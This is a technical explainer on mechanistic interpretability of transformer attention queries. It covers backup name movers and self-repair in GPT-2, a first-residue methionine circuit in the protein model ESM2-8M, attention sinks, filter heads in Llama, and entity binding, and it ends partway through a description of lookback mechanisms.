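When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers in the full model, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads now wrote the correct name. The researchers used the label "backup name movers" for the eight heads outside the existing groups whose direct effect exceeded 2% after the knockout. Four of these behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one favours the first "John", and one attends to the second "John" and lowers the logit for "John".

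*Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes much of the compensation to another case of Q-composition. The name movers write "Mary" into the residual stream at the final position, where later heads form their queries. This makes backup heads attend less to "Mary", so without the name movers they attend to it more and raise its logit. Negative name movers normally attend to the name that the model is about to predict and lower its logit. Without the name movers, they attend to "Mary" less and so lower its logit less.

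This can't explain all eight backups. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9, and in an earlier layer than 10.0, so knocking out those three can't change their queries. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) leaves both heads out of its test of self-repair for this reason. Wang and colleagues selected backups by their effect after the knockout, so a head could qualify even if its effect hadn't grown.

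In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured the growth directly. Head 10.2 contributed 0.05 to the logit difference in the intact model and 0.31 after the name movers were removed. Head 11.2 went from lowering it by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. But 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, three of the four backups that most resemble name movers, each contributed about the same in both conditions, so they look more like minor name movers that were active all along.

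Compensation can also distort the ranking of heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the output of name mover head 9.9 with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by 0.294, which ranked the head 12th of 144. When they instead ran the model on the unrelated-names sentence and inserted the head's normal output, the logit difference rose by 2.575, the largest effect of any head. In the first experiment, changes in the rest of the network offset most of the loss of 9.9's normal output.

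Insertion gave values near zero for the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads because of the AND-gate blind spot described earlier. A head's importance therefore depends on what the rest of the network is doing during the test.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, used this dependence to search for backup heads. They ablated each remaining head twice, once with the name movers present and once with them removed, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. A documented backup outranked another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing the name movers and all eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The backups' high ranking is in some tension with Vaidyanathan and colleagues' three heads that did not grow, but the two groups used different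 measures. Gong and colleagues counted changes across the whole output distribution, not only the gap between two names.

Compensation also occurs outside this task. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports it for many late-layer heads on ordinary text, including in Pythia 1B. The repair is incomplete, so ablation still leaves a small loss.

### Testing the whole circuit

To test the circuit's faithfulness, one of their three criteria, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated everything outside it except the MLPs. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. The result depends on the replacement values. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead replaced each outside head's output, at every position, with its output on an individual altered sentence, the logit difference fell by 1.44.

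Faithfulness also can't detect missing backups. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the complete 26-head version. The completeness test addresses this by removing the same set of heads $K$ from the circuit $C$ and from the full model $M$, then comparing their logit differences, written $F$:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

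If the circuit contains everything relevant, the two should stay close for every $K$. They did when $K$ was a random set or a whole group of heads, tests that the smaller circuit failed. But a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit leaves out some of what the model does on this task. Those sets mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret them.

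The minimality test checks whether each head belongs in the circuit by looking for a set of other heads whose removal reveals that head's contribution. All 26 heads passed, but some changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

The circuit also suggests that repeating the other name as well could mislead the model. After an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. The rate was only 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned John instead, so the added length did not cause the errors. This fits a mechanism that relies on detecting repetition, although Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of the example without the circuit.

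### Solving the task without changing the query

A model can identify the indirect object without following GPT-2's route. Adhikari, whose two-layer model relied mainly on Q- and V-composition, also trained single-layer models, where no composition is possible, on the same task. These models gave their answer at an end marker that followed the repeated name. The model with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about one half, while the model with two heads solved every case.

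At the end marker, one head's output pointed roughly towards the sum of the two names' directions. The other's pointed roughly towards the correct name minus the repeated one. Adding them cancels the repeated name:

$$(\text{Mary} + \text{John}) + (\text{Mary} - \text{John}) = 2\,\text{Mary}$$

The query at the end marker depends only on the marker and its position, so it is identical for every sequence and can't contain information about which name was repeated. The second head attends mostly to the position where the repeated name always appears, and its OV circuit partly subtracts what it copies.

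This shortcut relies on a rigid format in which the repeat always comes immediately before the end marker. In Wang and colleagues' sentences, the second "John" is several words back, at a distance that varies with the template, so a query tied to one fixed offset would often miss it. The two-layer model used composition even though its inputs had the same rigid format. Adhikari suggests that training may find composition more easily than a solution that keeps two heads' outputs in separate parts of the residual stream.

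## A protein model's first residue: a query assembled over several layers

In GPT-2's name task, the query at "to" depends on which name the sentence repeats. Jedryszek and Crook (2026, *Retrieval and competition*) studied a small transformer trained on proteins and traced a query that depends mainly on position.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, each called a residue. A protein language model treats each residue as a token and learns to predict residues that have been replaced by a mask token. ESM2-8M, the model in this study, has 8 million parameters and six layers with 20 attention heads each. Unlike GPT-2, it has no causal mask, so each position can attend to positions before and after it. A beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, which doesn't represent a residue, precedes every protein.

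Cells start almost every protein with methionine (M) because the genetic signal that starts protein synthesis also codes for it. Cells often remove the methionine afterwards, so a finished protein may begin with a different amino acid. Jedryszek and Crook masked the first residue of 500 proteins that begin with another amino acid, and the model predicted M for most of them. In a second set of 63 sequences, which included shuffled proteins and random strings, M ranked first in 57. The other six each repeated a single amino acid, and M ranked second in all of them. The model seems to have learned that proteins start with M without learning when cells remove it.

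### From BOS to methionine

To find where the prediction comes from, Jedryszek and Crook zeroed one attention layer or MLP at a time at the masked position. Only the attention in layer 6 mattered much: without it, M lost first place in 91% of sequences. Removing just one of its heads, L6H8, had this effect in about 65%. (Here layer numbers start at one and head numbers at zero.)

L6H8 attends almost exclusively to BOS. Blocking that connection lowered the M logit as much as removing the whole head did. The vector the head writes has a cosine similarity of about 0.37 with the direction that raises the M logit fastest, which is higher than for any other head in the layer or any other amino acid. The head therefore copies something from BOS that favours M.

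These ablations left the processing at BOS intact. When Jedryszek and Crook zeroed components at every position, the MLPs in layers 1, 2 and 4 became necessary too. These MLPs shape the key and value at BOS and the query at the masked token. In a circuit of these MLPs and layer 6 attention, M ranked first in every sequence when the MLPs ran at both BOS and the mask, and in none when they ran at only one of the two. Layer 1 attention can also build a usable query. When it replaced the MLPs at the mask in another test, M ranked first in 80.4% of sequences.

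BOS and L6H8 are present whichever residue is masked, but the full model predicts M almost exclusively at the first residue, so something must make L6H8 behave differently there.

### Two votes or one query

One candidate is L1H8, a head in the first layer. Jedryszek and Crook tested it and L6H8 separately and together, and recorded how often M ranked first:

| Heads in use | M ranked first |
|---|---|
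| L1H8 alone | 50% |
| L6H8 alone | 5% |
| Both, with their outputs merely added | 15% |
| Both, with L1H8's output feeding L6H8's query | 100% |

The result was 100% when L6H8 received L1H8's output as an input, and 15% when it did not and the two heads' outputs were only added together. If each head independently increased the model's preference for M, the two results would be the same. The added outputs did worse than L1H8 alone, so 15% is not a reliable measure of what two independent contributions would achieve, but the gap to 100% is too large for that to matter.

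This test shows that the heads compose, but not whether L1H8 acts on L6H8's query, keys or values. To find out, Jedryszek and Crook ran the model on the same protein twice, first with the first residue masked and then with an internal one masked, and patched activations from the first run into the second. Patching BOS, which supplies the key and value that L6H8 uses, had little effect. Patching L6H8's query made M the top prediction in 93% of cases.

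That query combines the content that earlier layers wrote into the masked token with the rotation that RoPE applies for its position. The content alone restored M as the top prediction in 34% of cases, and the rotation alone in 1%. A top-ranked prediction is all or nothing, which can exaggerate such contrasts, so the gap between the M logit and its strongest competitor is a useful check. Moving the mask inwards lowered this gap by 5.83. The content alone restored 1.43 of that and the rotation alone 0.31, which add up to 1.74, but the two together restored 4.09. More than half of the recovery therefore depends on having both, much as in the AND-gate arrangements described earlier.

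### How the masked token gets its position

Every masked token starts with the same embedding, like the blanks in the diffusion models discussed under induction, and RoPE adds no position vector to the residual stream. A masked token can still pick up information about its position through attention, because RoPE makes attention scores depend on distance. BOS is always one token before the first residue, so a head that attends to BOS only at that distance will copy BOS's value into a masked first residue and something else into later masks.

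Jedryszek and Crook looked for such heads by placing the mask at an internal position and giving selected heads the rotations they would have at the first residue. Swapping the rotations of 12 heads in layers 1, 4 and 5, along with L6H8's, made M the top prediction in 79.3% of runs. The rate was 6.3% with only the first head they selected and 71.6% with the first five, so the positional signal is spread over several heads. Removing the BOS values from the 12 upstream heads lowered the rate to 1.8%, while keeping only the BOS values preserved most of the effect, at 68.8%. Earlier heads therefore copy from BOS to build the query, and L6H8 uses that query to fetch the signal for M, also from BOS.

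For most of the upstream heads, rotation alone accounts for nearly all of the preference for BOS at the first residue. The exception is L4H3, where rotation accounts for only 10% of the preference and the rest depends on content in the residual stream that Jedryszek and Crook have not identified.

GPT-2 small also has early heads that write position for later heads to use, although its residual stream already contains position vectors. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, found five such heads in its first layers. Three attend mainly to BOS, whose value is the same for every query position, but the amount of attention they give it varies. The query contains the position vector, and a regression on that vector explained 91% to over 99% of the variation in these heads' attention to BOS.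 Each head therefore adds more or less of a fixed vector depending on position, and the attention left over for nearby tokens also varies with position.

The result is a second position code, mostly in directions that the original one doesn't use. When Adler and colleagues removed this code from the five heads' outputs and left the original in place, the loss rose by 0.0117 nats, about 38 times as much as when they removed the same directions from other first-layer heads. The increase was still small, and it was largest for tokens inside numbers, at 0.028 nats. The attention patterns that changed most belonged to layer 2 heads. Changed patterns alone are weaker evidence of Q-composition than the query patches in ESM2-8M. Adler and colleagues found no such cluster in Gemma-2, which uses RoPE.

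### Splitting the score by length, angle and frequency

What does the assembled query do to the attention score? L6H8's queries and keys have 16 entries, which RoPE rotates as eight pairs at different speeds. Because a dot product is a sum over entries, it splits into one term per pair, or frequency band. Each band holds a two-dimensional piece of the query and of the key, and the dot product of two such pieces is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them:

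$$q \cdot k = \sum_{f=0}^{7} q^{(f)} \cdot k^{(f)} = \sum_{f=0}^{7} \lVert q^{(f)} \rVert\, \lVert k^{(f)} \rVert \cos\theta^{(f)}$$

In *What are you sinking?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025) had already written the first token's attention score as the product of two vector lengths and a cosine. Jedryszek and Crook applied this factorization to each band separately and measured which factor changes with position.

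A rotation turns a vector without stretching it. Since $R^\top R$ is the identity, $\lVert Rq \rVert^2 = q^\top R^\top R\, q = \lVert q \rVert^2$. So if a band of the query is longer at the first residue than elsewhere, the difference must come from what earlier layers wrote. A change in angle can come from either the content or the rotation.

When keys have equal length, their cosines with the query determine how they rank by score. Lengthening the query multiplies every score by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same but more attention goes to the highest-scoring key. For example, scores of 2 and 1 give attention weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Doubling the query's length changes the scores to 4 and 2, and the weights to 0.88 and 0.12.

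Jedryszek and Crook apply this division of labour to each band, and it holds within a single band. But the full score is the sum over eight bands, so lengthening one of them increases its effect on the ranking. Suppose one key matches the query only in the first band, contributing 2 per unit of query length, and another matches only in the second, contributing 1. With both bands at length 1, the first key scores 2 and the second scores 1. If the first band shrinks to 0.15, the first key scores only 0.3 and ranks below the second, although no angle has changed.

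The fastest band accounts for about 42% of the positional change in the score. Between the first residue and position 10, its average query length fell from 1.14 to 0.15, and its cosine with the BOS key fell from about 0.8 to near zero. In three slower bands, the query lengths changed little but the cosines changed sign.

Over all bands, Jedryszek and Crook attribute 39% of the positional difference to length and 61% to angle. The split depends on a convention, because there are two ways to divide a change in which both factors move. If the query piece has length $a$ and direction $u$ at the first residue, and length $b$ and direction $v$ at the internal position, then

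$$a u - b v = (a-b)\,u + b\,(u-v) = (a-b)\,v + a\,(u-v)$$

In both versions, the first term is the effect of length and the second is the effect of direction. In the fastest band, $v$ is almost perpendicular to the BOS key, so a change of length along $v$ adds almost nothing to the score. Along $u$, the same change accounts for roughly 87%, based on the average lengths. Jedryszek and Crook's even split for this band is the average of these two very different results. For all bands together, the share due to length ranges from 15% to 62%. Both factors clearly contribute, but the data don't show which contributes more.

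### Removing the rotation and applying the wrong one

To test the effect of angle directly, Jedryszek and Crook rotated L6H8's query as if the masked token were up to 50 positions further along, and left the keys unchanged. In lysozyme, an enzyme in their test set, M's lead over its strongest competitor rose and fell about every six tokens. The fastest band rotates one radian per token, so it completes a circle in $2\pi \approx 6.28$ tokens, which matches the cycle.

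A wrong rotation can therefore suppress M, but removing the rotation from the masked token in any one layer only lowered M's logit, and M remained the top prediction. Jedryszek and Crook explain that removing the rotation takes away a helpful signal, whereas a wrong rotation turns the query away from the BOS key.

BOS has index 0, so RoPE does not rotate its key. A query with no rotation therefore interacts with the BOS key as if the two tokens were at the same position. The first residue is only one token from BOS, so removing its query's rotation is equivalent to moving the query by one position, which shifts the fastest band by one radian and hardly affects the slow ones. For a mask at position 10, by contrast, removing the rotation undoes most of the misalignment with BOS.

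This also explains what happened when Jedryszek and Crook isolated the circuit by ablating the rest of the model. The table shows how often M ranked first:

| Condition | Mask at first residue | Mask at internal position |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 100% | 0% |
| Full model without rotation | 100% | 0% |
| Isolated circuit | 100% | 41% |
| Isolated circuit without rotation | 100% | 100% |

Without rotation, the isolated circuit treats every mask as if it were next to BOS and predicts M everywhere.

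### Competition between circuits

The full model avoids false predictions of M at internal positions even without the rotation, so other components must contribute. Jedryszek and Crook argue that these components raise the logits of other amino acids above that of M. Their clearest evidence comes from the first residue, where they followed a mask with a growing run of alanines. The M logit stayed about constant while the alanine logit rose, overtaking it after nine or ten residues. When they masked some of the alanines in a run of 20, M returned to the top at about eight to ten masks in total.

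They also copied L6H8's activations from sequences where M won into six sequences that each repeated one amino acid, but M did not win in any of them. The head's usual output is evidently too weak to outweigh a strongly repetitive context.

Competition from other circuits only partly explains why the model does not predict M at internal positions. Jedryszek and Crook attribute this to competition rather than to anything inside the M circuit, but patching in the first-residue query restored M in 93% of internal cases with every competitor still active. The query at an internal position must therefore retrieve less of the M signal. The rise from 0% to 41% in the isolated circuit shows that competitors suppress the signal it does retrieve. Jedryszek and Crook have not identified the competing circuits.

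### Passive sink or retrieval

L6H8 gives nearly all its attention to the first token, which looks just like an attention sink in an attention map. Researchers disagree about what attention sinks do. Some think they let a head do nothing by default when it finds no match. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks keep a deep model from blending its tokens together too much. When they changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the other positions' representations if they had removed the BOS token.

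Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that some tasks require a sink. In one such task, the model must output the average of the earlier tokens when it reaches a trigger token, and zero at all other positions. A one-layer softmax model can make its error arbitrarily small only by putting almost all its attention on BOS at every non-trigger position. If it attended to ordinary tokens there, it would have to shrink their values to near zero, and would then have nothing to average at the trigger. ReLU attention, whose weights need not sum to one, solves the task without attending to BOS. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a result from trained models that also fits this view, that ablating the heads with the strongest BOS sinks does little harm.

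On the other view, the first token supplies something the model uses. Ruscio and colleagues describe sinks as reference points that fix a shared coordinate system for all tokens. In models with standard RoPE, they attribute the first token's role to RoPE leaving it unrotated. That explanation is doubtful, because shifting every token's position by the same amount would leave all the scores unchanged. Jedryszek and Crook confirmed this in a control that shifted queries and keys together.

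*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) separates the BOS token from the first position by moving BOS to 16th place in Llama 2 7B. The sink score at the first position fell only from 0.93 to 0.92, and BOS still attracted a sink at its new location, so both the token and the position matter.

Jedryszek and Crook present L6H8 as a case of retrieval, and their ablations support this. When they removed the BOS values from the upstream heads, M still ranked first in 82.5% of sequences. When they removed them from L6H8 as well, M ranked first in 1.8%. If L6H8's attention to BOS had no effect, removing the BOS value should have changed little. The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B attends to BOS when its trigger is absent, whereas L6H8 attends to BOS most strongly when its condition, being at the first residue, is met.

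It retrieves a fixed preference, though, not information about the protein. In a model with a causal mask this would be unavoidable, because BOS can attend only to itself. *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) lifted that restriction at one layer, so that BOS could gather information from the whole prompt. Qwen3-VL-8B's average accuracy on four image-and-text benchmarks rose from 77.3% to 78.6%, a gain about the size of the reported standard deviations. ESM2-8M has no causal mask, yet patching BOS between runs with different mask positions made little difference to the prediction of M.

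The two views need not conflict, since different heads can use the same token differently. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found both kinds of sink in DINOv2, a family of image transformers. Some sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, and zeroing them barely changed the model's final representations. Others had value vectors of ordinary length and added nearly the same vector at every position, and removing their contribution did change the result. By this test, L6H8 belongs with the second kind, although it adds its vector selectively.

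L6H8 is only one head, responsible for one very simple prediction in a six-layer model, and larger protein models may handle the first residue differently. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) reports neurons that respond selectively to BOS in two other protein models, ESM-3 and ESM-C. These models evidently distinguish BOS from ordinary residues, but showing whether any head retrieves a prediction from BOS would take ablations like those on L6H8.

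## Filter heads in Llama: a query that carries a search criterion

In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) studied queries that depend on a category named in a question, such as "fruit". They worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers. A typical prompt lists a bus, a peach, a scooter, a phone and a pen, followed by a request for the fruit and then "Answer:". At the final colon, some heads in the middle layers attend mostly to "Peach". Sen Sharma and colleagues called them filter heads, after the programming function that returns the items of a list that meet a criterion.

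Because the question comes after the list, the preference for one item has to come through the query, as it did with "Mary" and "John". The query's content is less clear. It could hold the criterion "is a fruit", but an earlier layer might already have found the answer, in which case the filter heads' query would specify "peach" or the second item.

### Moving a query into another prompt

To find out, Sen Sharma and colleagues moved queries between prompts with different questions and no list items in common:

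1. They ran the model on a source prompt, such as a request for the fruit among a cherry, a knife, pants and an ambulance, and saved a head's query at the last token.
2. They ran it on a destination prompt, such as a request for the vehicle among a binder, a peach, a watch, a scooter and a phone. The head attended to the scooter.
3. They ran the destination prompt again with only that query replaced by the saved one. The head now attended to the peach.

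The source list contained no peach, so the query did not simply match an item from that list. The source answer, the destination answer and the target of the patch always differed, so copying the source answer could not count as a success. Sen Sharma and colleagues also saved each query before RoPE rotated it, so the patch transferred the query's content and the destination prompt determined the rotation. Changing the content is usually enough here, whereas the first-residue head in ESM2-8M needed both the content and the rotation to change.

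Patching one head rarely changed the model's answer, because the other filter heads kept their original queries and backup heads could compensate. Sen Sharma and colleagues therefore trained a mask to select a group of heads. For each head $h$, the patched query is

$$q_h \leftarrow m_h\, q_h^{\text{source}} + (1-m_h)\, q_h^{\text{destination}}$$

where $m_h$ is 1 if the head belongs to the group and 0 if it doesn't. Training on 1,024 examples adjusted the mask to minimise

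$$-\,\text{logit}(\text{target}) \;+\; \text{average logit of the other items} \;+\; 0.02 \sum_h |m_h|$$

The last term penalises every head included, so a head stays in the group only if it helps enough to outweigh the penalty. The mask selected 79 heads, less than 2% of the model's total. Patched alone, the strongest head (head 19 in layer 35) raised the target's logit by 3.55 and the next strongest by 1.35, while most of the others listed in the paper raised it by less than 0.2. Patching all 79 together changed the answer more often than patching 79 heads chosen by their attention patterns or by their individual effects.

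The causality score is the share of test pairs in which patching the whole group makes the target the most probable item on the destination list, ignoring words outside the list. Each score comes from 512 examples that the model answers correctly without intervention. The researchers patched the last two tokens, "Answer" and the colon, because the model may already start selecting an item at "Answer". A single source query carried some information about the answer's place in the list, so they averaged each query over versions of the prompt with the answer in different places. This raised the scores by 7 to 10 points.

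### How general the criterion is

Sen Sharma and colleagues trained the mask only on object categories. They repeated the search in Google's Gemma 2 27B, and the table shows how well the selected heads in Llama and Gemma carried other criteria.

| Criterion | Llama 70B | Gemma 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Type of object | 0.863 | 0.824 |
| Person's profession | 0.836 | 0.770 |
| Country of a landmark | 0.576 | 0.410 |
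| Person's nationality | 0.504 | 0.305 |
| Rhymes with a given word | 0.041 | 0.018 |

Random groups of 79 heads in Llama scored zero. With 512 examples per score, the gap between objects and professions is within sampling error. The drop for landmarks and nationalities exceeds sampling error, and lack of knowledge doesn't explain it, since Llama answers at least 99% of those questions correctly. The cause may lie in the keys. Adding a line before the list that told the model to recall each person's nationality or each landmark's country raised the scores to 0.625 and 0.670. Because the line came first, it could change what the model computed at each name.

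The filter heads' attention failed to follow criteria based on rhyme, counting letters or alphabetical order, so these heads seem to handle meaning rather than spelling or sound.

Longer lists made little difference, and the score for objects stayed near 0.8 with seven wrong items. The language of the prompt also mattered little. In Gemma, Sen Sharma and colleagues moved queries between English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai, and the scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.85, no worse than when source and destination shared a language. Moving queries between single-line and bulleted lists gave scores of about 0.8 in either direction.

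Another control tested whether the query holds the answer itself. A query holding the source answer "plum" might match "apple" better than "watch" simply because plums resemble apples. Sen Sharma and colleagues therefore used source lists with no matching item, so earlier layers had no answer to find. The transferred query still selected the right item in 410 of 512 cases (0.80).

They also added the queries from two prompts, for example one about fruit and one about vehicles. When the destination list contained one item that met either criterion, the model chose it in 65% of cases. This is plausible because an item's attention score under the combined query is the sum of its scores under the two separate queries, so an item that scores high on one criterion can keep most of its advantage.

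### Swapping the keys

A criterion in the query is useful only if the keys contain the matching information. In the destination prompt above, the patched fruit query leads to the peach. Sen Sharma and colleagues also swapped the keys of the matching item and an unrelated one, such as the peach and the watch, while leaving their values in place. The filter heads then attended to the watch, and the model chose the unrelated item in 432 of 552 cases (78.3%). The category must therefore be in the key, and the match doesn't depend on the value the head then copies. The test covered only single-token items.

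It is less certain what the heads write afterwards. Sen Sharma and colleagues patched the filter heads' outputs from one prompt into another that listed the same items in a different order. This raised the logits for both the source prompt's answer and the item that held that answer's old position in the second prompt. The heads may pass on the item, its position in the list, or both.

### Tasks that rely on filter heads

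A criterion can be used for more than selecting an item. Sen Sharma and colleagues searched for filter heads separately in each of six tasks, then ablated them by letting the last token attend only to the beginning-of-sequence token in those heads.

| Task | Heads found | Accuracy without them | Accuracy without as many random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the matching item | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
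| Give its letter in a multiple-choice list | 45 | 0.4% | 100% |
| Name the first match | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Name the last match | 145 | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count the matches | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Say whether there is a match | 21 | 98.6% | 99.2% |

The four selection tasks clearly depend on these heads. The multiple-choice result is far below chance, so the ablation damages more than the choice of item. It blocks everything the heads would have read, including what the model needs to answer in the right form.

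Counting and checking for a match remain mostly intact. Heads found on the checking task had little causal effect even on that task, so Llama probably answers such questions in another way. Heads found on counting partly worked for selection, but selection heads did not work for counting. Heads found on one selection task generally scored at least 0.70 on the others, although those found on multiple choice scored lower.

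The queries transferred between tasks slightly less well than the heads did. A fruit query from one task could often make the model apply the fruit criterion in another, but queries from the "first match" and "last match" tasks transferred poorly. Those queries may combine the criterion with the instruction about which match to name.

### When the question comes before the list

Llama answers 99.3% of object questions correctly whether the question comes before or after the list. But when the question comes first, swapping the filter heads' queries hardly ever changes the answer. In this order, every item can attend to the question, so the model can check each item while processing it, mark the ones that match, and only have to find the mark at the end. Sen Sharma and colleagues compare the two strategies to lazy evaluation in programming, where a program computes a result when it needs it,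 and eager evaluation, where it computes the result in advance.

To test for marks, they replaced the residual stream at each item with the residual stream at the same word in a neutral text. This removes anything the question contributed to the item. Accuracy fell to 46.1% with the question first, but stayed at 96.1% with the question last. The question-last test is mainly a check for side effects, since items that come before the question can't contain marks.

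Sen Sharma and colleagues also planted a mark on the wrong item. Suppose the question asks for the vehicle in a list of a watch, a peach, a truck, a monkey and a knife. They replaced the monkey's vectors at every layer with those from a prompt requesting an animal, and every other item's vectors with those from prompts whose criterion that item failed. They also replaced the last two tokens' vectors, one layer at a time, with those from a prompt with a different question. When the question came before the list, the model chose the marked item if this second patch was in an early layer. In a late layer, the patch carried over the answer already computed in the source prompt. When the question came after the list, planting a mark had almost no effect.

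These experiments show that the deciding information is at the items, but they don't isolate the mark itself because they replace whole vectors. They also don't show whether later heads find a marked item through its key or receive the mark through its value.

The two strategies also overlap. In Gemma, Sen Sharma and colleagues moved queries between the two orders:

| Source prompt | Destination: question last | Destination: question first |
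|---|---|---|
| Question last | 0.824 | 0.412 |
| Question first | 0.190 | 0.055 |

A query from a question-last prompt changed the answer in 41% of question-first prompts. The items in question-first prompts therefore still have keys that match a category, and a strong enough query can override the marks. Queries from question-first prompts had much less effect on prompts in either order. They seem to carry a weaker version of the criterion, as expected if the model needs it less at the end.

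Order matters more when judging an item requires further text. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) examines multiple-choice questions about a passage. If the options come before the passage, the causal mask stops the model from checking them against the passage as it processes them, so it has to match them at the end. Accuracy was lower in this order, and step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap from 14.72 to 7.47 points. Recognising a peach as a fruit requires no passage, which may be why Llama does equally well in both orders.

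### What writes the criterion into the query

Sen Sharma and colleagues did not trace which earlier components write the criterion into the filter heads' queries. Patching a finished query can't identify them. If one component contributes $(1,0)$ to a query and another $(0,2)$, the patch transfers $(1,2)$, as it would if a single component had written the whole vector. More than 2,200 heads and MLPs are in the layers before head 19 of layer 35. Finding which of them write the criterion would take path patching into the query.

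Filter heads occur across many layers, so the later ones may build their queries partly from the output of earlier ones. Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest this as one reason the unaveraged queries contained the answer's place in the list. Function-vector heads, which carry a representation of a task demonstrated by examples, are another possible source. Ablating 79 of them reduced accuracy on selecting an item to 88.3%, but swapping their queries almost never transferred the criterion. They may instead supply information about the form of the answer.

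Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, traced the construction of a query in a related task. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that processes images and text, a strip of panels that each contained a shape and a letter, and requested the letter inside, say, the star. The answer depends on three groups of heads:

- At the word "star", 16 binding heads match the request against the image and write the location of the matching panel.
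- At the final colon, 16 relay heads copy that location from the word "star".
- Also at the colon, 32 gaze heads use the location in their queries to attend to the panel and retrieve its letter.

Replacing the binding heads' outputs with those from a run on another image and question redirected the answer to the other run's panel in 85.9% of cases. When Gandikota and colleagues also held the gaze heads' queries at their original values, the model gave its original answer in 98.4% of cases, so the location affects the answer through those queries. In a separate test, relay heads that read only the patched word "star" were enough to redirect the answer in 89.0% of cases.

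Unlike the filter heads' queries, the gaze heads' queries contain a place rather than a criterion. In Qwen3-VL, the criterion is in the binding heads' queries, one stage earlier. Patching eight heads' queries at the shape word made the model answer for the other run's shape in 81.0% of cases. The word "star" is at the query position there, so its embedding could supply much of the criterion. In Llama's prompts, the query position is the final colon, so at least one earlier head must bring "fruit" to it from the question, directly or through the tokens in between.

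## Entity binding and belief tracking: how a query identifies the right entity

Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", a model has to answer "Ann". Llama's filter heads can find "peach" with a query for "fruit" because a peach is a fruit in any text. But Ann is connected with pie only in this sentence, so the model has to record the connection while processing the sentence and find it again when the question comes, which researchers call binding.

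Word order makes the problem harder. "Ann" comes before "pie", and the causal mask keeps information about later tokens out of the residual stream at "Ann". A query that contains only "pie" therefore has nothing to match in the key at "Ann", so the query has to identify Ann in some other way.

### Binding and ordering identifiers

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models tag both members of a pair with a shared identifier, the binding ID. They worked mainly with LLaMA 30B and short texts that put Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, followed by a question about where one of the two lives. In their account, the vector at each name or country is a sum of its content and an identifier for the $k$th pair:

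$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

Here $e$ is the person and $a$ is the country. The two identifiers $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ can be different vectors, as long as the model can match them.

If this is right, swapping the identifiers of France and Thailand should make the model place Alice in Bangkok. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two identifiers by averaging over 500 samples, then added it at the first country and subtracted it at the second. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the identifiers of the names had the same effect, but when both pairs were swapped, accuracy was at least 97%. Adding random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

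Binding IDs also transferred between tasks. In a version with three people, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the original binding IDs with ones from a task about coloured shapes. Accuracy was 71%, compared with 33% for guessing. They also found a question-answering task in which the model bound entities by a different method, so binding IDs are common but not universal.

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that the identifiers mostly encode the order in which entities are first mentioned, which they called the ordering ID. They gave Llama 2 7B lists that put seven objects in seven boxes, starting with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, and then asked what was in Box Z. In the middle layers, the vectors at the box names in the question lined up along one direction in order of first mention. Moving the vector at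 "Z" one step along this direction changed the answer from "coffee" to "stone", and a second step changed it to "map". Further steps sometimes repeated or skipped an item.

An ordering ID encodes Box Z's place as first among the boxes rather than its token position. Adding filler words before the list moved every token in the list but barely changed the values along the direction. This also explains why Feng and Steinhardt could exchange the RoPE positions of two names without breaking the pairs. The identifiers were already in the vectors, so changing the positions later did not alter them.

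However, order of mention is different from binding. The ordering direction was still there when Dai and colleagues replaced the statements with text like "the coffee and Box Z are scattered around", which doesn't put anything in a box. Matching by order gives the right answer only when the text introduces both members of each pair in the same order. Dai and colleagues edited vectors only in the question, and did not identify which heads write or use the ordering IDs.

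### Pointer, address and payload

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, proposed a mechanism that puts ordering IDs to work in queries and keys. They call it a lookback, and it has four steps:

1. An early token acquires a reference, such as "first character".
2. Attention copies the reference to a later token that holds something worth retrieving. This copy is the address, and the content next to it is the payload.
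3. Attention also copies the reference to the token where the model will need the payload. This copy is the pointer.
4. A head there builds its query from the pointer. The query matches the key built from the address, and the head copies the payload.

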